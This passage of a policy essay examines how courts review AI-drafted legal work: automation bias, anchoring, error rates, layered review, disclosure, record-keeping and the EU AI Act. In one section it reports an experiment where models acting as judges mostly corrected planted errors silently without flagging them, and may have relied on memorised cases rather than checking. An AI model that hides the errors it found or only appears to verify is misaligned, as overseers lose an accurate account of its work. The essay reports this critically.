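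The most transferable lesson from Dane County is a warning about which evidence to trust. The commissioners could truthfully have said that they considered the score, used their own judgment and often overruled it, but their decisions still shifted towards the score and became no more accurate. A court that asks judges whether they feel in control of a drafting tool, or counts how often they edit its drafts, could get equally reassuring answers without learning whether the tool's errors get through review.

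### How judges respond to advice from software

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole in *Man and Machine* and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so they must have rejected some good advice. Judges in real courts often overrule the scores, and one study found that the influence of a sentencing score in Virginia fell over time.

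Overruling software is valuable when the judge has relevant information that the software lacks. The review describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were too ready to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little.

Research in Harris County, Texas, also suggests that missing information matters. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple rules could not explain between 2% and 33% of bail decisions, depending on the magistrate. When the researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions, they traced every one to an error in the data, charges in another county, or case details missing from the dataset. A reviewer given only the software's inputs would lack this information.

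The same researchers report that one magistrate gave similar cases the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. Disagreement between a person and software is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong. Williams suggests instead measuring how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates matter, because a judge who rejected every draft would catch every error but save no time.

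Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence of over-reliance in the research on risk scores, and think this should ease fears of automation bias. That seems fair for the scores, but too reassuring for AI drafts, which their review leaves out. An official who distrusts a crude number may be much less suspicious of a polished argument with citations. They also report that judges in Dane County followed the score 70% of the time, but that is close to how often decisions matched the score when commissioners never saw it. When commissioners did see it, their decisions matched it 75.5% of the time.

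Evidence from outside the courts is less comforting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with help from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

That is worrying for judicial work because some errors in a draft take much more effort to correct than others. A judge can delete a false sentence in seconds, but restoring an argument that the draft left out means finding it in the brief, reading the cases and perhaps changing the outcome. If judges respond as the participants did, the errors that take the most work to fix are the most likely to survive. The effect could be smaller in chambers, because judges have more training and more at stake than people doing a labelling task and, according to the report, automation bias varies with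 the task and with accountability.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Software can also anchor a judge who has not yet formed a view. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring. They also count as evidence a 2012 study of real sentences, which used people's mistakes in calculating the ranges recommended by sentencing guidelines as a kind of natural experiment. The judges in those cases had received faulty recommendations by accident.

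*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments from before 2025 that compared judging a case before seeing an AI's assessment with judging it afterwards. Participants judged cases on the basis of testimony, with support from AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who gave their own judgment first were closer to what the testimony indicated than people who saw the AI's assessment first. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the advantage was not statistically significant in the larger second experiment.

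Forming a view first therefore protected people from bad advice, and may have done little harm when the advice was good. But a judge has far more to read than the participants did, and reading all of it first would use up most of the time a summary saves. For a motion, a workable compromise might be for the judge to read both briefs, write down a provisional result with one or two reasons, and only then open the draft. The Los Angeles evaluation could test whether this is enough.

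Researchers have also begun to study AI as an aid to the reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) came out of a collaboration with judges, research attorneys and staff at the Los Angeles court. Courts enter default judgments against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. These cases are a good place to study help with checking because the absent defendant cannot point out that the plaintiff has claimed too much, and the court's reviewer may be the only person who would notice.

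### Where the tools go wrong

How much work a reviewer has to do depends partly on how often the tool fails. Williams quotes older tests in which general-purpose models answered between 58% and 82% of questions about case law incorrectly, a far higher error rate than that of the legal research products in the Stanford study. Both sets of figures are now out of date, and the tests used different methods, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how much more accurate a specialised product is.

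More recent results suggest that errors cluster where the law has changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. They were reliable on established contract principles and older cases, but struggled with newer legislation, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, which governs certain court remedies. Their rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%. A judge who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed these errors. It would be safer to choose which answers to check based on how recently the law changed.

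Williams describes a similar problem in New York, where a judge complained of "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings. A filing might cite a real case that supports the argument but omit binding decisions from the judge's own appeals court. Reading the cited case would not reveal the mistake, because the citation is accurate.

Omissions may also be more common than inventions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on medical records in which AI summaries contained hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At those rates, a doctor who checked 20 summaries would often find nothing wrong, but 10,000 summaries would include 147 cases of hallucination and 345 of omission. The rates for legal files could be higher or lower. *Flow-by-Flow* also points out that a summary can reverse the meaning of its source without stating anything false. For example, a summary of the supervisor's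 testimony in the age-discrimination case could quote his denial accurately and leave out his later admission.

### Can another model do the checking?

If people tire of checking, a court could use a second AI model to review the first one's output. An experiment with models in the role of the judge gives some idea of how well this might work.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) gave eight models lawyers' material containing a planted error, along with the correct record. The error appeared in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), and three models produced 81 of those. The overall rate was well below the 20% that the researchers had set as the mark of a serious failure. But the models may have memorized the real cases in training and avoided the error without checking anything, which would not be possible in a new lawsuit.

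The models also tended to avoid the error without mentioning it. They named and corrected it in only 9% of rulings under a basic instruction, and in 25% when the researchers stated the judge's obligation explicitly. Claude Opus 5 improved from 53% to 84%, while two other models did not improve. A silent correction keeps the error out of the ruling, but nobody learns that the lawyer's material was wrong or that the same mistake may be in other filings. A court that uses AI as a checker should therefore ask it for a list of suspected errors and their locations instead of a new draft. A person could then open each source, and the court would have a record to learn from.

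### How many errors get past two reviewers

The following example uses invented figures. A court system produces 10,000 AI drafts in a year, and 5% of them, or 500, contain one serious error. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors, which leaves 100.

The court then adds a second reviewer who also catches 80% of errors. If the two reviewers are independent, meaning the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other, the second catches 80 of the remaining 100 and leaves 20. But if the second misses half of the errors the first missed, 50 remain, two and a half times as many.

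The second reviewer in the less favourable case may be just as good at finding errors overall. Someone who caught 350 of the 400 errors the first reviewer had found, and 50 of the 100 the first had missed, would also have an overall rate of 80%, but only those 50 catches would be new. A court that wants to know what a second review adds should therefore test it on errors the first reviewer missed.

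In practice, reviewers are likely to share blind spots. Two law clerks in the same chambers use the same research database and have similar training, so they may overlook the same omissions. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught the invented citations in the Georgia divorce case. Judge Wingate's new rule requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently. That review will help most if the second clerk starts with the case file, before reading the draft or the first clerk's notes. A court could also have one person check the citations and the other read the transcripts for anything the draft left out.

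### When checking costs more than it saves

Each layer of review also takes time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI saves three hours of writing on each of the 10,000 drafts, or 30,000 hours in all. The first reviewer spends an hour and a half longer on each AI draft than on one by a colleague who knows the file. A second reviewer, who starts from the file, spends two hours on each draft.

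| Who checks the drafts | Serious errors left | Extra hours of checking | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 0 | 30,000 |
| One reviewer | 100 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Two fully independent reviewers | 20 | 35,000 | −5,000 |
| Two reviewers, the second missing half of what the first missed | 50 | 35,000 | −5,000 |
| One reviewer, and a second for the riskiest 2,000 drafts | 70 | 19,000 | 11,000 |

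Two full reviews take 5,000 hours more than the software saved. The last row shows a second review of only the riskiest fifth of the drafts, such as those involving long transcripts or recent changes in the law. Its figures are based on the assumption that these drafts contain 60 of the 100 missed errors and that the second reviewer catches half of them. This keeps most of the time saved by a single review and removes 30 more errors. It only works if the court can tell which drafts are risky, which requires records of past errors.

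Whether 70 errors is acceptable depends on how many there would be without AI. If law clerks made a serious error in 3% of the drafts they wrote themselves, and the same single reviewer caught 80% of those, 60 would remain. The court would then be accepting ten more faulty rulings a year in return for 11,000 hours of staff time. Some judges would accept that trade if it cut long delays, and others would refuse it in any case where someone could lose their home or their children. A court needs to have counted its own errors to know whether it is making this trade.

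### What effective review requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for human oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone must assign it to particular people and prepare them for it. It judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. The paper warns that a poorly designed system can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. A judge who must approve 40 AI drafts in one morning is in roughly that position.

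Reviewers first need enough time, and the court should set that time by the size of the file. A three-page order may rest on 400 pages of evidence, and checking it can take longer than checking a ten-page order on a simple fee dispute. The court also has to protect that time. If managers respond to faster drafting by giving each judge 30% more motions, judges will lose the hours meant for checking.

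The reviewer also needs access to the original filings, the transcripts and a current legal database. A draft's links cannot show what the draft omits, so the reviewer needs a guide to the file that the software did not create. On a summary judgment motion, each side's account of the important facts can be that guide. A law clerk could mark the facts that appear in the draft and look up the rest.

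Reviewers need the right knowledge for the kind of error they are checking for. An intern can confirm that a case exists but may not know that a later statute replaced its rule. An experienced judge may know about the statute but not that the software reads scanned exhibits badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists having accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias, so training should include examples of the particular tool's failures, not just general advice to be careful.

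A reviewer who finds a serious error must be free to reject the draft. Judges have the legal authority to do this, but a law clerk may hesitate to tell a judge that a draft is unusable an hour before the hearing. Courts should treat rejection as an ordinary option and schedule enough time to write the order without AI. If the only practical choice is to repair the AI's text, its structure and emphasis will probably remain even after the reviewer removes the worst sentence.

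Courts may find feedback on missed errors the easiest condition to neglect. In the invented example, a reviewer who handles 100 drafts will meet about five serious errors, catch four and approve the fifth. Without feedback, the reviewer knows only about the four catches and has no reason to change anything. Experience of failure may make people more careful. In a survey of 380 law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. The survey cannot prove that exposure changes behaviour, because the students described their own habits and careful students may find more fabrications.

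Gaube and colleagues recommend having some people check each output and others look for patterns across many cases. A court could take a random sample of approved drafts and have someone prepare the same rulings from the file, without seeing the AI's text. If 10,000 approved drafts contained 100 missed errors, a sample of 300 would contain about three. That is too few for a precise error rate, but reviewers could study each error and work out why the judge missed it.

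## How the frameworks compare and what they leave undecided

Most courts that allow AI have not said how they will check whether their judges' review works. A comparison of five frameworks shows several other gaps.

| | US federal guidance | Los Angeles pilot | New York policy | Judge Smith's order | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Each court may define them | Research, summaries and help with tentative rulings on civil motions | Any suitable task, unless a judge or supervisor forbids it | Administration, editing, summaries and research | Summaries and administration; not recommended for legal research or analysis |
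| Reserved tasks | Deciding cases | Judicial decisions and discretion | Judgment, discretion and decisions | Finding facts, applying the law and deciding | Outcome, reasoning, assessment of evidence and discretion |
| Who approves a tool | Local courts | Court leadership | The courts' technology division | Not stated | A judge-led steering group |
| Who verifies | The user (recommended) | The judge, who must review and edit drafts | The user | Not stated | The responsible judicial office holder |
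| Disclosure | Users should consider it | Only if AI wrote the whole document | Not stated | One general public statement | Not generally required |
| Records kept | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but Copilot Chat logs prompts and answers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evaluation | Not stated | Quarterly | Security check before approval | Not stated | Pilots and continuing review |
| Consequence of breach | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

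The federal column is based on the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' summary of its unpublished guidance, and Smith's column is based on National Law Review's account of her order. Some gaps in those columns may come from the summaries rather than the frameworks.

All five reserve the decision to the judge, but they differ on how AI may be used in the work leading up to it. Smith uses AI for legal research, which the English guidance advises against. Descriptions of the Los Angeles pilot also differ. Mihalovich and Johnson reported in May 2026 that judges were using the tool to help draft tentative rulings. A month later Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, said fears that judges use generative AI to draft orders were misplaced, according to Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since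 a tentative ruling is not yet an order.

India's Gujarat High Court has a stricter policy. It prohibits AI for drafting orders and for sentencing but permits "support in drafting", according to *Justice in the time of algorithms*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald. A judge there would still have to decide which uses count as support and which count as drafting.

No framework in the table has its own penalty for breaking it, although ordinary rules on judicial conduct and employment still apply.

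### Should the parties be told?

Judges in England and Wales do not generally have to describe how they prepared a judgment, even if they used AI. The best argument for this policy is that judges need privacy to think. A judge may try out a weak argument or write half an opinion and then change her mind, and she would do so less freely if the losing side could read every step. Courts also do not normally tell litigants what a law clerk recommended or who wrote the first draft.

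In its policy for England, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary sees no reason for lawyers to mention AI if they use it responsibly, though this depends on context. But judges may ask people without lawyers whether they used a chatbot and what they did to check its answers.

Smith's public statement costs little and reveals nothing about her deliberations. But because it is general, it gives a litigant nothing specific to challenge.

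A notice in each case would let a litigant ask the judge to look again at a remark that a summary might have missed, or object to the tool itself. A small business suing Google in Los Angeles would want to know if one of the Google models in the court's tool had summarised its evidence, just as it would want to know if the judge's law clerk had recently worked for Google's lawyers. The comparison with law clerks therefore supports disclosing conflicts of interest, even though clerks' advice can stay secret.

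A notice that software summarised the depositions also does not reveal which side the judge favours. The privacy argument is much stronger for withholding the prompts and drafts than for withholding the fact that a judge used a tool.

The main objections to individual notices are practical. Losing parties might appeal because of the notice alone, and people would soon stop reading notices if they also covered spell-checkers. The federal guidance asks users to weigh disclosure against confidentiality, local rules and the judiciary's integrity, among other things. A cautious user could treat several of these factors as reasons not to disclose.

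The Los Angeles rule, which covers only documents written entirely by AI, is easy to apply, but who wrote a document is a poor measure of how much AI influenced it. A one-page AI summary could shape a ruling even if the judge writes every word of it.

A list of tasks that require notice would work better. Courts could give notice when AI summarises evidence, proposes an outcome or drafts reasons, but not when it helps with scheduling or spelling. They could also send AI chronologies to both sides before the hearing. A chronology does not recommend a winner, so sharing it would reveal little about the judge's thinking, and the parties would have good reason to correct any errors. If AI writes a memo assessing their arguments, the case for keeping it private is about as strong as for a law clerk's memo.

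### Should courts keep prompts and outputs?

A party who is notified that the court used AI will usually still need a record to find out what went wrong. The English guidance advises judges to turn off the history in public chatbots, which it says should permanently delete conversations after 30 days. This protects privacy but also destroys evidence. If a judge asks a chatbot about a point of law in January and rules in June, the conversation will be gone months before anyone can question the ruling.

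Some judges would prefer to keep no record of their prompts. Law clerks can throw away their notes and early drafts, and a judge who expects others to read her prompts may avoid asking a useful but embarrassing question. She might also switch to a chatbot on her own phone, which would be worse for both confidentiality and record-keeping.

The case for keeping every prompt and answer is clearest in the Mississippi and New Jersey rulings. Those records would show what the law clerk and the intern asked and which errors came from the software.

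Courts could reduce this conflict by keeping a usage log separate from the prompts and answers. The log would list the tool, model version, user, time and files involved. It would reveal little about the judge's thinking, so the court could keep it for years and use it to find every case affected by a faulty update. The prompts and answers are more sensitive, so the court could seal them until the time for appeal had passed and let only a judge with no role in the case open them. The retention period should start with the final ruling, since a summary may be months old by then.

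Access to the logs matters as much as their storage. Where administrators can retrieve the logs, as in New York, a court could require a judge's written permission for each search and record who viewed them.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, offers some guidance on records that the five frameworks lack. Auditability is one of the 15 principles in its guidelines for courts, according to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. Broadly, a system is auditable if someone can later examine how it worked. The guidelines do not bind courts, but a court that took this principle seriously would have to save the tool's answers, because a language model may answer differently if the prompt is repeated.

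A 2023 survey cited in UNESCO (2024), a consultation draft of the guidelines, shows the need for such guidance. Of the judicial operators who responded, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. Many were therefore using AI without instructions about what to save. Records would also help evaluate claims of faster work. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI-assisted tools in Argentina increased case processing by nearly 300%. An auditor would need the tools' output and the final decisions to see whether the extra speed came from better preparation or from less checking.

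### Must the judge read the papers before the draft?

The English guidance requires judges to read the underlying documents but does not say whether to do so before or after seeing the AI's output. The order could matter a good deal, because experiments on anchoring suggest that a first answer influences later judgment.

Sir Colin Birss described one English use of AI in a speech covered by New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). Judges write their judgments in the normal way, and AI then suggests changes to produce an anonymised version. The judge can accept or reject each suggestion. The tool may still miss a name, but it cannot influence a decision that the judge has already made.

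For other work, reading the AI's draft or summary first has advantages. In a 2,000-page file, a summary can point the judge to the disputed events. Many judges have long read a law clerk's memo before the evidence, and busy judges might quietly ignore a rule requiring them to read every page first.

Reading the papers first protects the judge's independence and makes omissions easier to notice.

Under the compromise, judges would read both briefs and note a provisional result before opening the software's draft. This would be hard to enforce by trust alone, but the software could withhold the draft until the judge had typed that result and a reason. A judge in a hurry could still type "denied" without reading anything. But the court could count how often judges switched from their own result to the software's, which nobody can measure if the draft comes first. These notes would be part of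 the judge's deliberations, so the court should seal them along with the prompts.

### What result should end or expand a pilot?

The Los Angeles court's executive officer told Mihalovich and Johnson that the court will keep its tool in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable". Riverside has set no thresholds yet. Waiting to set criteria is reasonable in the first weeks, when a court may not yet know which errors to count. But after a year of spending and training, the people who chose the tool may accept whatever results they get.

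Before they see a pilot's results, courts can write down the conditions for stopping it. If confidential material leaks or an issued ruling contains a false statement, the court could pause the pilot until someone finds the cause. The court should end the pilot if the tool saves no time once staff have checked its work, however accurate the drafts are, or if reviewers miss too many of the errors.

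The last condition is difficult to test by waiting for real mistakes. Suppose 1% of rulings prepared without AI contain a serious error, and the court wants to know whether the tool doubles that to 2%. By a standard statistical calculation, the court would need about 2,300 rulings prepared with AI and 2,300 prepared without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone would then have to recheck all 4,600 against the case files.

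Planting errors is much quicker. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted omissions, their true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. The court could plant the same omissions in drafts by law clerks and see whether reviewers catch more of them. If they catch 80 in the clerks' drafts, the court has good evidence that AI drafts need a different kind of check. The test would not measure how often the tool makes such errors, so the court would also have to count omissions in a sample of the tool's real drafts.

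Whether to expand AI use into criminal and family courts is a separate question for each task, since the risk depends on the task as well as the court. Deccan Herald's article argues that risk varies with the tool, the litigant, the stage and the type of case, and contrasts child custody with traffic violations. Using AI to anonymise family judgments, as English judges already do, is a much smaller step than using it to summarise a custody dispute.

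Each new use should therefore have its own test on old files from the same kind of case. The court should also record which side each error hurts. Suppose a tool makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 summaries of motions to suppress evidence. If 10 hurt defendants and 10 hurt prosecutors, the tool may be inaccurate without favoring either side. If 18 hurt defendants, it is biased in practice, even though its overall error rate is the same.

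The best argument for expansion is that people in criminal and family courts suffer most from delay. A defendant may be in jail awaiting trial, and a child may be living in temporary care. Britain's planned test of AI assistants in the Crown Court, described in Scottish Legal News, is partly meant to find cases that are ready for trial. Opponents can reply that the same people suffer most from mistakes, and that some of the harm is permanent. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, objects that he does not know everything the AI uses to reach a conclusion. Better test results would answer only part of that objection, because they can show how often the tool is right without explaining why.

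Someone other than the supplier should judge the results. The Deccan Herald article recommends that committees of judges, technologists, data protection experts and ethicists oversee a tool from the first proposal through performance monitoring. The secure testing space that Ho and Martin propose would also let courts run the tests themselves. Either arrangement would work better if the committee could stop a pilot without asking the executives who signed the contract.

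### What can a party do about an AI error?

A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin records hundreds of AI mistakes by litigants, lawyers and judges, including nearly 90 cases in California since August 2024, according to Mihalovich and Johnson. Most involve lawyers or people representing themselves, and courts have fined some of the lawyers. None of the frameworks in the table specifies a remedy for a party when the error is the court's own.

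The quickest remedy is a correction by the same judge. It takes little extra work because the judge already knows the case. But a judge who has just made an embarrassing mistake may be too ready to conclude that it changed nothing, as Judge Wingate arguably was when he called the errors in his order clerical.

Appeal courts usually reverse a ruling only if an error could have affected the result. This spares both sides a second hearing when, for example, a ruling cites one invented case alongside four real ones that fully support it. The winning side did nothing wrong and should not have to pay to argue the same case again.

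The same approach is less satisfactory when the AI replaced the judge's own work. Suppose an AI summary left out the supervisor's admission, and the judge ruled against the employee without opening the transcript. Another judge might reach the same result after reading everything, but the employee could still fairly say that no judge had considered her evidence before she lost. The best argument for a new decision by a different judge is that she was entitled to that consideration, whatever the result.

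She would also struggle to prove what happened, because the court has the prompts and the summary. Courts could deal with this by shifting part of the burden. Once a party shows that a ruling contains an important false statement or ignores important evidence, the judge would have to disclose whether AI was used on that passage and recheck the passage against the file. If the judge could not explain the error, a colleague would review the ruling.

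Another problem is that an AI fault may come to light after the deadlines for challenging a judgment have passed. A party in a US federal civil case normally has 30 days to appeal, and a judge can reopen a final judgment because of a mistake, usually within a year. A supplier might admit only later that an update damaged its summaries. The court could then use its usage log to identify the affected cases, but a right to reopen them would be useless to people who never heard about the fault. The court should therefore write to the parties in each affected case and start a new deadline from the date of the letter.

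Cost is the last obstacle. Judges generally have immunity from claims for damages, so the parties would pay for a repeat hearing unless the court waived its fees or the supplier's contract required it to contribute. For a self-represented litigant, the most useful remedy may be a letter that identifies the error, along with a quick check by another judge.

### The European Union's binding rules

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) answers some of these questions in legislation. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and places duties on both the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them. The Act does not apply to courts in the United States or in England and Wales, but it is a useful contrast because the courts it does cover cannot waive it through their own policies.

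The high-risk category includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. A tool that reads the file in an age-discrimination case and drafts a ruling would clearly qualify. According to the Act's introductory text, the category excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff.

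Many useful tools fall between these two. A system in a high-risk area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, or preparing for a later assessment. A tool that polishes the grammar of a finished judgment would probably qualify. The exception should not easily cover summaries, though a supplier might argue that they are just preparation, because a summary can determine which facts the judge notices. The supplier makes the initial assessment of whether the exception applies and has an interest in avoiding the stricter duties.

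General chatbots create a further difficulty because the category depends on what a system is intended to do. Copilot Chat was not designed specifically to help judges assess evidence. A court that adopted such a product for that purpose could take on the supplier's duties under the Act, a heavy burden for an institution that did not build the software. The consequences are less clear if one judge did this without permission.

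For high-risk systems, human oversight is partly a design requirement. The supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are more demanding than a rule that a judge verifies everything, because a supplier could break the law by selling a tool whose errors users cannot reasonably find.

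Under the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must also tell them so and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short for litigation. People can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right does not include a new hearing, so national law would still determine whether the ruling stands.

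Unlike the frameworks in the table, the Act provides for penalties. A company that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, and regulators may not interfere with courts acting judicially, so a careless supplier faces a stronger threat of penalties than a careless judge.

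Courts will have to wait for most of this protection. The Act's high-risk duties for AI systems used in courts were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The best argument for the delay is that suppliers needed detailed technical standards that were not ready. However, the delay also gives European courts another sixteen months in which they can adopt these tools without those duties in force.

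### What evidence can settle

Courts could settle some of these disagreements by experiment, including the one over the order of reading. To find out whether logging discourages judges from using a tool, they could compare how often judges use it before and after logging begins. They could also survey litigants to find out whether a specific notice about AI worries them more than a vague one.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. If notices of AI use reduced trust, a court administrator might conclude that judges should stop giving them, but someone who believes litigants have a right to know would conclude that courts should use AI in ways people can accept. Evidence also cannot determine how much privacy a judge deserves while thinking, or whether a person who lost a case that nobody properly read should get a new hearing even if the result was probably right.

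Most decisions about AI in court involve both kinds of question. Suppose an experiment found that reading the papers first takes three extra hours per motion and prevents one serious error in every 200 motions. Preventing each error would therefore take 600 hours of judges' time. A court might reasonably refuse to spend that much time on disputes over photocopying bills but agree to it in cases where a parent could lose a child.
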